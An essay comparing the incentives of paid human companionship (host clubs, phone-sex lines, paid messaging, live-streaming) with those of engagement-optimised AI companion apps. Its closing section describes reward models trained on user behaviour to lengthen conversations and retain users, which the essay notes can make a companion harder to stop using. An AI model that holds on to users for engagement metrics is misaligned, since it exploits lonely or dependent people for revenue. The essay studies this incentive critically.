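# What paid-companionship industries reveal about the incentives of engagement-optimised AI companions

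## What is sold in paid companionship and in AI companion apps

Commercial intimacy is the sale of attention, affection or romance, with or without sex. The trade is old and takes many forms, from American dance halls where men paid for a partner by the song to Tokyo clubs where women pay for an evening with an attentive young man. Over roughly the past decade, software companies have begun to sell something similar. An AI companion is a chatbot built or used for an ongoing relationship, as a friend, partner or confidant.

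For about a century, sociologists and anthropologists have recorded how workers in paid companionship treat their customers, and how that treatment changes with how payment is arranged. AI companion companies have commercial reasons for engagement optimisation, which means designing or training a product to increase how long, how often or for how many months people use it. How much the research on human workers helps predict the behaviour of AI companions depends on what the two industries have in common, beginning with who pays whom.

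### The trades

| Trade | Who pays | Who performs | Who owns the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi-dance halls (United States, mainly 1920s and 1930s) | Men, many of them recent immigrants | Young women | The hall's proprietor |
| Hostess clubs (Japan) | Mostly men, often older and with careers | Women | The club owner |
| Host clubs (Japan) | Women, often young | Men, mostly young and working-class | The club owner, with hosts often self-employed |
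| Phone-sex lines | Mostly men | Mostly women, often working from home | The company that runs the line |
| Paid messaging with online creators | Subscribers | The creator, or someone posing as the creator | The platform, sometimes alongside a management agency |
| Live-streaming with gifts | Viewers | The streamer | The platform, often alongside a talent agency |
| AI companion apps | Users, and sometimes advertisers | A language model playing a character | The company that also controls the performer |

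In a taxi-dance hall, a man gave the woman of his choice a ticket, typically worth ten cents, for each dance. Paul Cressey, who studied the Chicago halls for *The Taxi-Dance Hall* (1932), found that some lonely men came as much for company as for dancing.

At a hostess club, the customer sits with a woman who pours his drinks and keeps up the conversation. Unseen Japan's *Why Japanese Nightlife's "Attention Economy" Is Better Than Sex* describes the usual bill as an hourly fee plus extras, such as a charge for keeping a particular woman at the table. Japanese law bars these clubs from offering sexual services.

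In host clubs, men sell companionship to women. *The Art of Seduction and Affect Economy* (Takeyama, 2008) dates the first host club to the mid-1960s in Tokyo and describes men who sell "romance, love, and sometimes sex", often at exorbitant prices. Hosts use the word *gijiren'ai*, or pseudo-romance, for acting as if in love with a customer in order to sell. Many clubs have also let customers drink on credit (*urikake*) and pay later. Industry estimates cited by Unseen Japan put the number of clubs at a little over 1,000 and their yearly takings near ¥170 billion (about $1 billion), but no official statistics exist.

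Of the paid-companionship trades, phone sex is the closest to a chatbot because the customer gets only a voice. In *Sex Work for the Middle Classes*, the sociologist Elizabeth Bernstein (2007) quotes a woman who left a string of jobs selling espresso, records and clothes for phone work she could do from her studio apartment.

Paid messaging came with subscription platforms such as OnlyFans, where fans pay for access to a creator and often pay again for private messages. A popular creator receives more messages than one person can answer, so some creators or their agencies hire "chatters" to reply while posing as the creator. A subscriber may have a long, confiding correspondence with several strangers working in shifts. In live-streaming, by contrast, the attention is public. Viewers buy virtual gifts that appear on screen, and the streamer thanks them by name.

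Most of these businesses use metered payment, charging by the minute, message, drink or gift. A flat subscription is a fixed fee for a period, regardless of use. Companies that depend on subscriptions track churn, the share of paying customers who cancel in a given period.

### Feeling as paid work

In *The Managed Heart* (1983), a study of flight attendants and bill collectors, the sociologist Arlie Hochschild named what the performer does in this exchange. Emotional labour is managing one's own displayed or felt emotion as part of a paid job. Hochschild distinguished two kinds. In surface acting, the worker changes only the display, as when an attendant smiles at a rude passenger while still angry. In deep acting, the worker changes the feeling itself, and the display follows. The attendant might picture the passenger as a frightened child in order to feel some real sympathy.

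The distinction matters to workers because they have to live with the feeling afterwards. Customers see only the display and have to guess what the worker feels. That guess is part of what a host or phone operator sells. Users of AI companions face a stranger version of it, because nobody can say with confidence whether a language model has any feelings to manage.

Many people think that affection someone has paid for is no longer affection. The philosopher Michael Sandel makes a version of this argument in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), where he says that one can hire somebody to do what friends do, but the payment dissolves the friendship it was meant to buy. Viviana Zelizer, an economic sociologist, calls the general position "hostile worlds", the belief that commerce and intimacy belong to separate spheres and damage each other on contact. In *The Purchase of Intimacy* (2005) she argues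 that this belief misdescribes ordinary life. Spouses support each other, parents pay nannies who love the children, and the sick pay carers who become close to them. People take care to match the payment to the relationship. A wage, an allowance, a tip and an engagement ring each mark a different relationship, and offering the wrong one causes offence.

Zelizer did not claim that every mixture of money and intimacy is harmless. But if she is right that payment itself does not corrupt a relationship, the problem to look for is a mismatch, where one party thinks the money belongs to one kind of relationship and the other knows it belongs to another. A host-club customer is misled in this way if she believes she is helping her boyfriend's career while he counts her as a client. A regular who enjoys the flattery and knows its price has not been misled, though Sandel may well be right that neither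 customer has bought a friend.

Bernstein's research provides evidence that many customers are of the second sort. In *Temporarily Yours* (2007), she uses the term "bounded authenticity" for the sale of "an authentic, yet bounded, interpersonal connection" that ends with the paid encounter. The clearest case is the "girlfriend experience", in which an escort offers warmth and conversation along with sex. In a review of the book, Ann Lucas (2008) explains that the clients Bernstein describes want both the connection and its limit, and aren't settling for it because they lack something better. Some also have good sex at home with partners they love. Lucas doubts that this is as new as Bernstein suggests, and thinks it more likely that the internet-era economy spread a service that already existed. She also notes that not all indoor sex workers embrace it.

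The limit does not hold for everyone. In compensated dating, customers pay for a date that may include sex. *More than bounded authenticity* (2018), a study of the practice, attributes much of its appeal to the chance that the arrangement might become an ordinary romance. Some customers knew the emotion was performed and others believed it was genuine, but men in both groups ended up frustrated or in despair. So knowing what they are buying protects customers less than Bernstein's cases might suggest. *Consuming authenticity*, which applies Bernstein's idea to paid intimacy and slum tourism, concludes that the benefits go mainly to the consumer rather than the seller.

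A conversation with an AI companion involves no human seller who could become exhausted. It also lacks the limit on the encounter that is the second half of Bernstein's idea. A host club closes for the night and an escort's booking runs out, but an app has no set end to the encounter unless its makers add one.

### AI companions and the people who use them

A companion app runs on a large language model, the same kind of system that powers ChatGPT. In *Explaining companion chatbot*, Luis Rijo (2026) describes three layers around the model: a definition of the character's persona, a store of memories about the user, and a set of human-like cues. According to court filings, the cues at Character.AI, a service where users build and share characters, include typing indicators, pauses, and an "um" or "uh" in the speech. These cues make the output easier to mistake for a person's without making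 the answers more accurate.

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) examines the five most-used dedicated companion apps that centre on simulated relationships and customisable characters. Replika gives each user a single companion, an animated avatar with a room the user can furnish and a "diary", so that the character seems to go on existing while the app is closed. Nomi is plainer, with no games or shops, but it offers memory, voice calls and group chats with several characters. Paradot gives its characters a job, a city and a backstory. HiWaifu mainly offers anime characters and role-play, and Linky resembles a dating app with slot machines. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) describes the design goal of such products as "attachment rather than efficiency".

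Rauh and colleagues cite counts of 16 active AI companion apps in 2022 and 337 in July 2025. Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users by May 2026, according to Rijo. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) reports that Novi's lesser-known service reached nearly 6.5 million a month in late 2025.

The number of people who have an AI companion depends on the definition. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots (Jeffrey Gottfried, William Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Only 4% use one for companionship, and 10% for emotional support or advice (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five use one for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

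Three months later, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classed 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users", nearly seven times Pew's 4%. But its definition covers anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. Self-entertainment was by far the most common, at 66% of the group. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when feeling lonely, and 9% for romantic chat. That 20% is about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure. The two surveys probably describe much the same population, in which perhaps one adult in twenty is a core user and many more are casual users.

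The Elon survey is more useful on which products people use. Lee Rainie and Jason Husser (2026), who ran it, asked 1,000 people from the broad group more detailed questions. In the past six months, 83% of them had used ChatGPT and 64% Google's Gemini, while 8% had used Character.AI. Any account of AI companionship should therefore include general assistants, which their makers sell mostly for work and information. Of these users, 53% say the chatbot is not a friend and 31% say it is. Asked about talking to it about personal matters, 36% say they would not miss it and 24% say they would miss it a lot.

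The pattern is similar in the UK. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, in which 31% of regular users of language models sought personal or emotional support from them, while only a small minority used companion apps.

Young people report more of this use, but the figures again depend on how the question is worded. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) reports that 9% of UK children aged 8 to 17 who use chatbots told the regulator Ofcom they do so for company or someone to talk to. Gallup asked a broader question of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and a third said they had used AI as a companion. Those who had were lonelier on average, but *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About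 AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) quotes the researchers' warning that the data cannot show whether the loneliness or the companion use came first. The highest figure is from *Me, myself and AI* (Autonomy, 2025), which reports four in five Britons aged 18 to 24 "interacting" with an AI companion, though this is weak evidence that they have relationships with one.

None of these numbers measures dependency on a companion, meaning reliance that the user finds hard to reduce and that harms their finances, health or other relationships. A person can use a chatbot every day and be fond of it without being dependent in this sense.

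### What fieldwork can show

Much of the evidence on paid human companionship comes from ethnography, in which researchers spend months or years among the people they study, watching, asking questions and sometimes taking part. Takeyama's *Staged Seduction* opens with an example. One night in September 2004, a 23-year-old host called Shin approached Takeyama on the street in Kabuki-chō, Tokyo's red-light district, and took her to his club for a first-visit price of 5,000 yen, about $50. A return visit could have cost at least four times as much. The hosts asked where she lived, what her hobbies were and how much she liked to drink, and she gradually understood that they were estimating her wealth. Afterwards Shin took her to a bar, confided his worries about his sales and insisted on paying. Financial accounts would not record these details, but an ethnographer can learn the techniques, the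 house rules and the reasons people give for what they do.

Even at that distance, Takeyama could not decide whether Shin liked her or was investing in a customer, and she later found that host-club clients often wonder the same thing about their own hosts. She worked only in clubs whose owners had agreed to let her in, and the worst-run clubs are presumably the least likely to agree. Bernstein's article draws on fieldwork in five cities and 15 long interviews, and she concedes that middle-class sex workers may not represent most sex workers.

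Above all, ethnography cannot show how common a harm is. Hosts and hostesses have a term, "pillow business", for sleeping with customers to keep them coming back, so the practice certainly exists, but its frequency is unknown. Unseen Japan cites industry surveys, none of them rigorous, that put the share of hostesses who have done it anywhere from about 10% to over 30%. Similarly, a researcher who meets a customer who has ruined herself can trace how it happened without learning whether she is one in ten or one in a thousand.

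App companies can log every message and payment, and could count such cases if they chose, but outsiders rarely see the logs. Rauh and colleagues, working as outsiders, followed a fixed script through each app on factory-reset phones, and two researchers independently annotated the later rounds. This method documents what the makers built, but not how many users are harmed by it.

A lesson from the human trades applies to a companion app only if the incentive behind it is also present in the app, and a resemblance between a host's text message and a chatbot's notification is weak evidence that it is. A host on commission earns more when his customer orders another bottle, and a company that sells virtual gifts inside its app earns more when a user buys one. A company that charges only a flat subscription earns nothing extra from longer conversations, because a subscriber who talks all night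 pays the same as one who logs in on Sundays, and costs more to serve. Its incentive is to prevent cancellations, so the relevant comparison is with how hosts treat a customer who is drifting away. The incentive is also less direct in an app than in a host club, because a host receives his own commission, whereas a language model earns nothing and the company's interest affects the conversation only through what the company designs, measures and trains for.

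## How the unit of payment changes the companion's conduct

The taxi-dance hall sold company in smaller units than any other trade in paid companionship. Cressey reports that a dancer had to accept any man who chose her and stay with him for as long as he kept paying. She kept half of each ten-cent ticket, and the proprietor paid for the hall and the orchestra out of the rest. The dances were short. In recollections gathered by Images of Old Hawaiʻi, a bell at one Honolulu hall rang after about two minutes, and customers would "change" if they didn't like their partner.

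At that pace, a dancer who never sat out would collect thirty tickets an hour, worth $1.50 to her. She earned the same whether thirty men danced with her once each or one man danced with her thirty times, so on a crowded night she had no financial reason to cultivate any one customer. On a slow night, a regular with a roll of tickets might supply most of her income, so she had a financial reason to make him feel preferred. The ticket also gave the customer some protection, because he had to decide at every bell whether to use another and always knew what he had spent.

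Cressey's evidence is good on the terms of the work but weaker on their effects. Proprietors refused to cooperate, so he sent observers into the halls as anonymous customers over five years, and he could not collect statistics. To isolate the effect of the pay scheme, we would want to compare the same work under two kinds of payment, and telephone sex comes close to allowing that comparison.

### Phone sex by the minute and by the call

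Flowers (1998), in *The Fantasy Factory*, compares the two main ways of billing callers, drawing on four months as an operator and interviews with 21 others. Because per-minute lines charged more the longer a caller stayed, operators looked for ways to fill time. Some sent callers to find a pen and paper, or asked them to hold while they hunted for a photograph. Some let a caller believe they would meet one day. Flowers concludes that an operator's best course was to build an intense relationship with a needy caller and get as much from it as possible before his first bill arrived, which could take thirty days.

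Other lines charged a single price for a block of three, fifteen or forty-five minutes. Once the caller had paid, extra minutes on the line brought in no more money. The operator wanted him off the line so that she could take the next call, though she also wanted him to ask for her again. The caller's incentive also reversed, since he now had a reason to delay his climax and use up the time he had bought. Flowers adds that flat-rate operators had the most freedom to hang up on abusive callers, because the company could still bill the full price.

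First-hand accounts of per-minute and per-call work fit this description. A writer for Salon (2001) took calls for 15 cents a minute, and the service explained that the length of each call mattered more than the number of calls. When the first caller mentioned a 45-minute talk with another operator, the writer began working out what such a call would pay ($6.75). King (2014), in *My Phone Sex Career During the Dawn of AIDS*, recalls a gay fantasy service of the 1980s that charged $40 a call. The job was to bring the customer to a climax within the typical thirteen minutes.

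But King also tried to convince each man that the excitement was mutual, because men who believed this were more likely to call again. The fixed price removed the reason to prolong a conversation but not the reason to fake affection. King's conduct didn't depend only on the price, though. Some calls ran long because a customer had started to grieve or cry, and King stayed on the line to calm him at no extra charge.

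Per-minute billing also discouraged candour. Eight of the operators Flowers interviewed volunteered that they had at first tried to counsel callers they thought were troubled, but stopped because the callers hung up. One used to tell men who said they loved her that they only loved what they imagined her to be. Her supervisor drew a finger across her throat and told her to say "I love you, too". The linguist Kira Hall, who studied five fantasy-line companies in San Francisco, reproduces part of a New York company's training manual. Under its guidance on keeping callers interested, operators were to tell a good story if the talk stayed clean and insist that it had really happened.

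The effect of the billing method depends on whether other callers are waiting, which these accounts mostly leave out. Suppose one line charges $2 a minute and another charges $20 a call. These prices are invented, and the example ignores the gaps between calls. The table shows what one operator brings in per hour.

| Price and demand (invented figures) | 6-minute calls | 12-minute calls |
|---|---|---|
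| $2 a minute, callers always waiting | $120 | $120 |
| $2 a minute, only four callers an hour | $48 | $96 |
| $20 a call, callers always waiting | $200 | $100 |
| $20 a call, only four callers an hour | $80 | $80 |

When callers are queuing, the per-minute line earns $120 an hour however long the calls are, because the operator is talking the whole time. Longer calls bring in more money only when callers are scarce. On the fixed-price line, short calls double revenue when people are waiting and make no difference when nobody is. So a company that charges by the minute has most reason to hold on to its customers when it has few of them, or when each one is expensive to find. Phone-sex companies were often in that position. *Lust Cause*, in Phoenix New Times, quotes an advertising executive who said that they spent many thousands of dollars on advertisements, and that wages were always the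 smallest part of their costs.

One of Flowers's regulars on a metered phone line, a lonely academic in a small Midwestern town, talked to her for two to four hours a night. During the Christmas rush, her supervisor sent her other callers while he waited on hold, rather than asking her to end his calls.

The comparison has gaps as a natural experiment. Nobody randomly assigned operators or callers to one kind of line, and a man who chooses a prepaid block may differ from one who lets a charge run. Flowers also did not publish call lengths for the two systems. She offers an informed account of the incentives, which the memoirs support.

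A better test took place inside her own workplace, where the operators stayed the same and the bonus changed. The advertised line cost about $15 for the first three minutes. Management also ran a "private line" at $49.95 for three minutes and gave operators a point for every three-minute call on it. Operators learned to chat for perhaps fifteen seconds, say that the room was too noisy to think, and ask the caller to ring back on the private line, without mentioning the price. About half of the night shift earned the top bonus every night, which was $100 for a hundred points. A hundred such calls would have brought the company nearly $5,000. Management later cancelled the bonus, blamed the operators for the trick it had taught them, and threatened to fire anyone who continued. Most were content to give up the points, though several of the most skilled left for other companies. While the bonus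 lasted, operators had tried to end calls on the advertised line within seconds, even though a longer call there was worth more without the points.

### Averages, ratings and messages

Some companies paid operators by the minute and also tied the rate to their average call length. The clearest figures come from a class action against Tele Pay USA, a national phone-sex company, though they are one side's allegations. According to Mahany Ertl's *Everything you were afraid to ask about phone sex workers*, a page from the firm of the plaintiff's lawyer, Tele Pay charged callers $5 a minute and paid Anne Cannon, an operator in Orlando, 10 cents of that as long as her calls averaged six minutes. Below that, her rate dropped to as little as 7 cents, or $4.20 an hour. The complaint also alleges that a manager kept reminding operators that the length of their calls mattered more than the number, which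 is almost exactly what the Salon writer had heard.

Under a threshold like this, a short call can reduce an operator's pay for calls she has already taken. Suppose she has taken ten calls totalling sixty minutes, an average of exactly six, and earned $6. She then gets a silent call that lasts a few seconds. The complaint says that Tele Pay counted silent calls, pranks and dropped lines in the average, so hers falls to about five and a half minutes. If the lower rate applies to all her minutes, as the complaint's hourly figures suggest, the silent call has cost her $1.80. To win it back, she has to get six extra minutes in total from later callers, on top of six minutes from each. Unlike the company in the table above, she therefore has a reason to prolong calls even when there is a queue.

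Averages can also work against a company's own safety rules. Former operators told Phoenix New Times that their employer required them to hang up on underage callers, then counted each of those calls as a zero in their averages. Flowers describes a milder version of the same incentive to keep children on the line. Her colleagues were proud of lecturing children about the dangers of 900 numbers, but the operator received credit for the minutes the lecture took, and whoever paid the phone bill was charged for them.

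Long calls are not in themselves evidence of harm. Heath's *The Surprising, Post-Pandemic Revival Of Phone Sex* profiles "Emma", a Canadian ecologist who takes calls in her spare time at $2.99 a minute, of which the platform keeps 65%. Her share is about $1.05 a minute, ten times what Cannon says she received, so Emma has a much stronger financial reason to keep people talking. Yet some of her customers want to be ignored for hours and pay her to do it, and she estimates that at least a fifth of callers simply want human contact. The platform also lets customers rate operators and gives the best performers more prominence, and Emma credits her income partly to her five-star reviews. Public ratings give operators some reason to care whether callers feel cheated afterwards, but they are a limited check because a customer can be delighted with a call he cannot afford.

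Where customers pay by the message, the company earns money from each reply rather than from time spent talking. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2023) obtained training materials from a company called Texting Factory, whose operators wrote to customers from invented profiles. Every message had to contain at least 75 characters, refer to something the customer had said, either in the conversation or in a file the company kept on him, and end with a question. When a man's interest flagged, operators could send a picture from the profile, which the training called "bait". A phone operator on a per-minute line could let a caller ramble about his new kitchen floor for twenty minutes, as one of Flowers's callers did, because the call was still earning money, whereas Texting Factory stopped earning when a conversation reached a natural close.

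### Expense accounts and quotas in hostess clubs

The person who enjoys the company doesn't always pay for it. In 1981 the anthropologist Anne Allison worked for four months as a hostess in an expensive Tokyo club, which she describes in *Nightwork* (1994). Most of the customers were white-collar men whose employers paid the bill, either to entertain clients or to strengthen ties among colleagues. A hostess lit the men's cigarettes and flattered them. She also put up with jokes about her body, because laughing together at the jokes helped the men relax with one another.

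The company was paying for a successful evening for the group. A hostess who drew one man into an absorbing private romance would have neglected the others at the table, perhaps including the client whose business the evening was meant to win. An expense account also takes some of the pressure off the customer's own savings. It makes him careless about prices, but the loss falls on a firm that can set a budget. Hostesses in such clubs did cultivate regulars, and flirtation was part of the work, but they could not exploit the payer's loneliness because the payer was a company.

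A generation later, the sociologist Rhacel Parreñas found different terms when she worked for three months as a hostess in a working-class Tokyo club and interviewed more than fifty Filipina hostesses for *Illicit Flirtations* (2011). Their customers were more often spending their own money. Clubs set the women quotas for sales and for *dōhan*, and could penalise those who fell short. A *dōhan* is a date outside the club, usually dinner, after which the customer goes with the hostess to work and spends money there.

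To meet a dinner quota, a hostess has to persuade a particular man to give up an evening, pay for a meal and then pay again at the club, and she has to do this several times a month. Being pleasant from eight until midnight is not enough, so she also phones him during the day and suggests that she wants to see him. The outing looks like courtship to him because outwardly it is courtship, but she also needs it to meet her monthly quota.

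The two clubs differed in more than payment. Allison was an American graduate student who could leave whenever she liked, while many of the women in Parreñas's study were migrants whose right to stay in Japan depended on their jobs, so the same penalty would hurt them far more. The comparison suggests that quotas push workers towards private attachments, but it can't separate the quota's effect from that of the worker's inability to refuse.

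### Why a ranking makes the last sale so valuable

Host clubs add competition between workers. Takeoka explains in *The Dark Underside of the Host Bar Industry* that a host receives a low basic wage and earns most of his income from what his customers spend, largely on champagne at several times its market price. Pay by results was part of the attraction for the men Takeyama studied, most of whom had little education and poor job prospects. The low basic wage also lets the club keep many hosts at little expense, with each host's success depending on his sales.

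A commission alone gives a host a steady reason to sell. If he keeps half of a ¥50,000 bottle, he earns ¥25,000 whether he sells it on the 3rd of the month or the 30th. But clubs also rank their hosts by monthly sales and pay extra to those near the top. Takeoka quotes a typical message to a regular customer on the eve of the deadline, in which the host says two more bottles would put him in the top three.

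A made-up example shows why he sends it. Suppose the prize for a place in the top three is ¥300,000 and he needs exactly two more bottles to get it. Selling both earns him ¥50,000 in commission plus the prize, or ¥350,000. Each bottle is then worth ¥175,000 to him, seven times its ordinary commission. That is also more than three times what the customer pays for it, so he would profit even if he bought the bottles himself.

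In practice he doesn't know what his rivals will sell that night, so the prize counts only in proportion to the chance of winning it:

value of one more sale = commission + (increase in the chance of the prize × prize)

If selling a bottle raises a host's chance of finishing in the top three by 20 percentage points, it is worth ¥85,000 to him: ¥25,000 in commission and ¥60,000 from the improved chance. For a host who is hopelessly behind or safely ahead, the bottle is worth little more than the commission. Pressure on customers should therefore be greatest near the end of the month and from hosts close to a cut-off. A woman could see the same host behave quite differently in the first and last weeks of the month, even if his feelings about her haven't changed.

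The bonus at Flowers's company rose in similar steps. Operators earned $50 for 50 points in a shift and $100 for 100, with nothing extra for totals in between, so an operator on 99 points could gain $50 from a single call. Ordinary salespeople seem to respond to such targets too. In *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts* (1998), the economist Paul Oyer found that American manufacturers sold more at the end of their fiscal years and less at the beginning, which is consistent with sales staff hurrying to reach annual targets.

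Unlike a fixed target, a ranking keeps moving. An operator was finished for the night once she had her hundred points, but a host can lose his place as long as a rival's customer is still ordering, so each host who appeals to his customers for help gives the next a reason to do the same. Economists call this a tournament, and employers like it because it draws out effort without anyone having to decide how much is enough. In a host club, the extra effort goes largely into persuading women to spend more.

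The competition also involves the customers. Clubs announce over a loudspeaker who has bought which bottle, and the host comes to the table to thank her, so everyone present knows what each woman has spent and on whom. Hosts also compete outside working hours by messaging customers, dating them and eating with them before opening time. Takeoka reports that many clubs overlook lateness or absence as long as a man's sales hold up. A bottle bought on credit counts towards the ranking too, even though the host must cover the debt if the customer disappears. Takeoka bases this on long fieldwork in Kabuki-chō but gives no figures for how much sales rise at the end of the month, which the clubs' own sales records would show.

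### Gifts in live-streaming

Live-streaming has produced better data, because the platform records every gift and the minute it arrived. Anyone can watch for free, and the streamer depends on the minority who choose to pay. Viewers don't have to give anything however long they watch, so the streamer has to make giving itself rewarding.

In *Do Larger Audiences Generate Greater Revenues Under Pay What You Want?*, Shijie Lu, Dai Yao, Xingyu Chen and colleagues (2021) tested how audience size affects gifts to streamers. A larger audience could increase gifts by making generosity more impressive, or reduce them by leaving each giver a smaller share of the streamer's attention. The researchers ran an experiment on a Chinese platform, adding artificial viewers to shows and recording what the real viewers did. Comparing large shows with small ones would have proved little, because popular streamers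 differ from unpopular ones in many respects.

The average gift per viewer mostly rose with the size of the audience, which suggests that people gave partly to be seen giving. The artificial viewers also attracted more real ones. With both effects combined, each additional viewer raised a show's income by about 0.01 yuan a minute, or roughly 1% of the average. Well-known male streamers who often used words of recognition gained the most. A streamer paid in gifts benefits from praising givers publicly by name, much as a host club does with its loudspeaker. The result is less applicable to private companionship, where there is no audience to impress.

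Many performers combine public and private payment. *Sex Cam Modeling* (Patella-Rey, 2021), which draws on interviews and the author's own experience of the work, found that live shows were only a small fraction of what most models did. They also sold private sessions, calls and text exchanges, and some managed more than a dozen sources of income. One model described answering notifications before getting out of bed, because customers in other time zones were always asking for something. A performer paid in this way can't easily tell in advance which messages are safe to ignore, because a friendly public reply can lead to a gift, a private booking or nothing.

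Payment also appears to alter the performer's manner from moment to moment. In *Happiness Begets Money* (2021), Yan Lin, Dai Yao and Xingyu Chen used software to score how happy streamers looked in video from more than a thousand live-streams, and tracked how expressions and gifts followed one another. When a streamer looked happier, viewers tended to send more gifts, and after gifts arrived, the streamer tended to look happier still. The study did not assign gifts at random, so a lively moment in a show might account for some of both effects. Software that scores smiles also cannot distinguish a pleased streamer from one doing what Hochschild called surface acting, and the viewers who sent gifts had only the smile to judge by too.

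## How AI companion companies earn money and what their systems learn to increase

Companion companies charge in most of the ways the human trades do, and often combine several in one app. Basic conversation is usually free. Fewer than 5% of users subscribe, according to research that Rijo cites by Deepsee.io, a firm that checks advertising quality. A company therefore has to earn its money from this small minority or find somebody else to pay for the rest.

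Companion apps still earn modest sums. According to Rijo, people spent $82 million on them in the first half of 2025, and a year later the romantic and adult apps alone took in $162.8 million in six months. Sensor Tower, a research company, estimates that the time people spend on companion apps more than doubled in the first half of 2026, according to DatingNews. Whether a company earns more from that extra time depends on how it charges.

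### What an extra hour is worth to the company

A flat subscription is the simplest case. Character.AI+, the paid tier of Character.AI, costs $9.99 a month. An extra hour of use doesn't raise the fee, but it adds to the company's computing costs because the model has to generate every reply afresh.

Virtual goods are closer to the drinks in a host club. MiniMax, the Chinese company that runs the companion app Talkie and its domestic counterpart Xingye, lets users top up an account and spend the balance on virtual items. In a draft document for its Hong Kong stock-market listing, MiniMax says it records income from a consumable item when the user consumes it, and spreads income from a lasting item over the time a paying user typically stays. An outfit for a character would be a lasting item, which the user pays for once, so later hours earn nothing more unless the user buys another. If an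 app instead charges credits for each message or voice call, every hour of talk earns money, as it did on the per-minute phone lines.

Advertising revenue also depends on use. MiniMax is paid when a user views or clicks an advertisement, so a longer session can include more paid advertisements. In 2024 advertising brought in $14.6 million of the $19.5 million that Talkie and Xingye earned, or 75%. In the first nine months of 2025 its share fell to 60%, while subscriptions rose to 35% and top-ups made up 5%.

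Most advertising of this kind still runs beside AI content, and Rijo cites a forecast that such placements will take more than 80% of American spending on AI advertising in 2026. But several firms now sell space inside conversations, and one of them, Taboola, opened its system to outside chatbot developers in June 2026. General assistants are moving the same way. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, notes that OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Most of the companion users in the Elon University survey had tried ChatGPT, so advertising could come to shape more companionship there than in any dedicated app.

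Companies can also use what people tell their companions. Scatter Lab states in the App Store listing for *zeta*, its character-chat app, that it may use usage data to track people across other companies' apps and may link what they write to their identity. It also advertises unlimited free chats and average use of more than two hours, in a description reproduced on AppGoblin's *zeta* page. An extra hour of chat gives such a company a little more material for targeting advertisements or training models. That material is worth far more in bulk than by the hour, and the training results below show why.

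### The value of a subscriber

If the same share of subscribers cancels every month, the average subscriber stays for one divided by that share. With monthly churn of 10%, that is ten months. So:

value of a subscriber = (monthly fee − monthly cost of use) ÷ monthly churn

The formula leaves out the app store's commission and the cost of finding the customer, and it treats a dollar next year as equal to a dollar today. The table applies it to a $10 subscription, close to Character.AI's price. The other numbers are invented, including the computing cost of 5 cents an hour and the 15 cents an hour that a free version of the same app earns from advertisements. For the free version, churn means the share of users who stop using the app each month.

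| Invented user | Hours a month | Monthly churn | Value on a $10 subscription | Value on advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 30 | 10% | $85 | $30 |
| Talks twice as much | 60 | 10% | $70 | $60 |
| Stays twice as long | 30 | 5% | $170 | $60 |
| Talks half as much, stays twice as long | 15 | 5% | $185 | $30 |

With a subscription, the company loses $15 if a user's hours double, but halving churn doubles the subscriber's value. The most valuable subscriber in the table talks for half an hour a day and rarely thinks of cancelling. That person is worth no more than an ordinary user to the advertising company, which gains as much from doubling the hours as from halving churn. The advertising company and an app that sells messages are both in a similar position to a per-minute phone line that has time for more calls.

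People who use an app heavily are presumably slower to cancel it, which gives a subscription company an indirect but limited reason to want longer sessions. In the example, increasing use from 30 hours to 60 raises profit only if it cuts churn from 10% to below about 8.2%.

*Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) reports an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about 3 cents per hour of use from subscriptions, and might earn five times that, or 15 cents, with advertising like social media's. Customers pay about $179 an hour to talk to Emma, the ecologist who takes phone-sex calls, which is roughly 6,000 times what the apps earn from subscriptions. At that price, she can spend time learning what each regular likes. A company earning 3 cents an hour can't pay anyone to study a customer as a host does, so it needs software that learns from millions of conversations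 what keeps people coming back.

### How a model comes to serve a metric

A company's choice of what to measure can lead a language model to hold on to customers, even if nobody instructs it to. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the five-step process used at Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters.

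1. **Log conversations.** Chai assembled 50 million partial conversations. Each ended with a reply from the chatbot, along with a record of what the user did next.
2. **Choose a signal.** Paying people to grade replies is slow and expensive, so Chai used behaviour instead. In the simplest version, a reply counted as good if the user wrote back. Other versions used star ratings, or whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply.
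3. **Train a reward model.** This is a second, smaller model that reads the recent conversation and a possible reply, and estimates how likely the reply is to produce the chosen signal.
4. **Select replies.** Chai's chatbot generated four candidates each time, and the app sent the one with the highest score. The chatbot itself stayed the same. A company can also use the scores to fine-tune the chatbot, so that it tends to produce high-scoring replies at the first attempt.
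5. **Test on live users.** Chai assigned users at random to the chatbot with or without the reward model and compared what they did. Its tests of who came back ran for thirty days, on groups of at least 10,000 new users.

Suppose a user writes that dinner with her sister went well, and the system can reply "I'm glad" or ask what they talked about. If people in the logs answered questions more often than remarks, the reward model gives the question a higher score. Texting Factory's managers had to think of the rule that workers should ask questions and put it in the training materials, whereas Chai's model can learn it from the logs without anyone thinking of it. A good friend might ask the same question, which is why engagement optimisation can improve a companion and also make it harder to stop using.

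A reward model trained on 12 million examples lengthened the average conversation by about 51%. Each tenfold increase in the number of examples added roughly 11 percentage points to that gain, so one more hour of conversation from one more user adds almost nothing.

Another test compared three signals. The changes are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users retained at day 30 |
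|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

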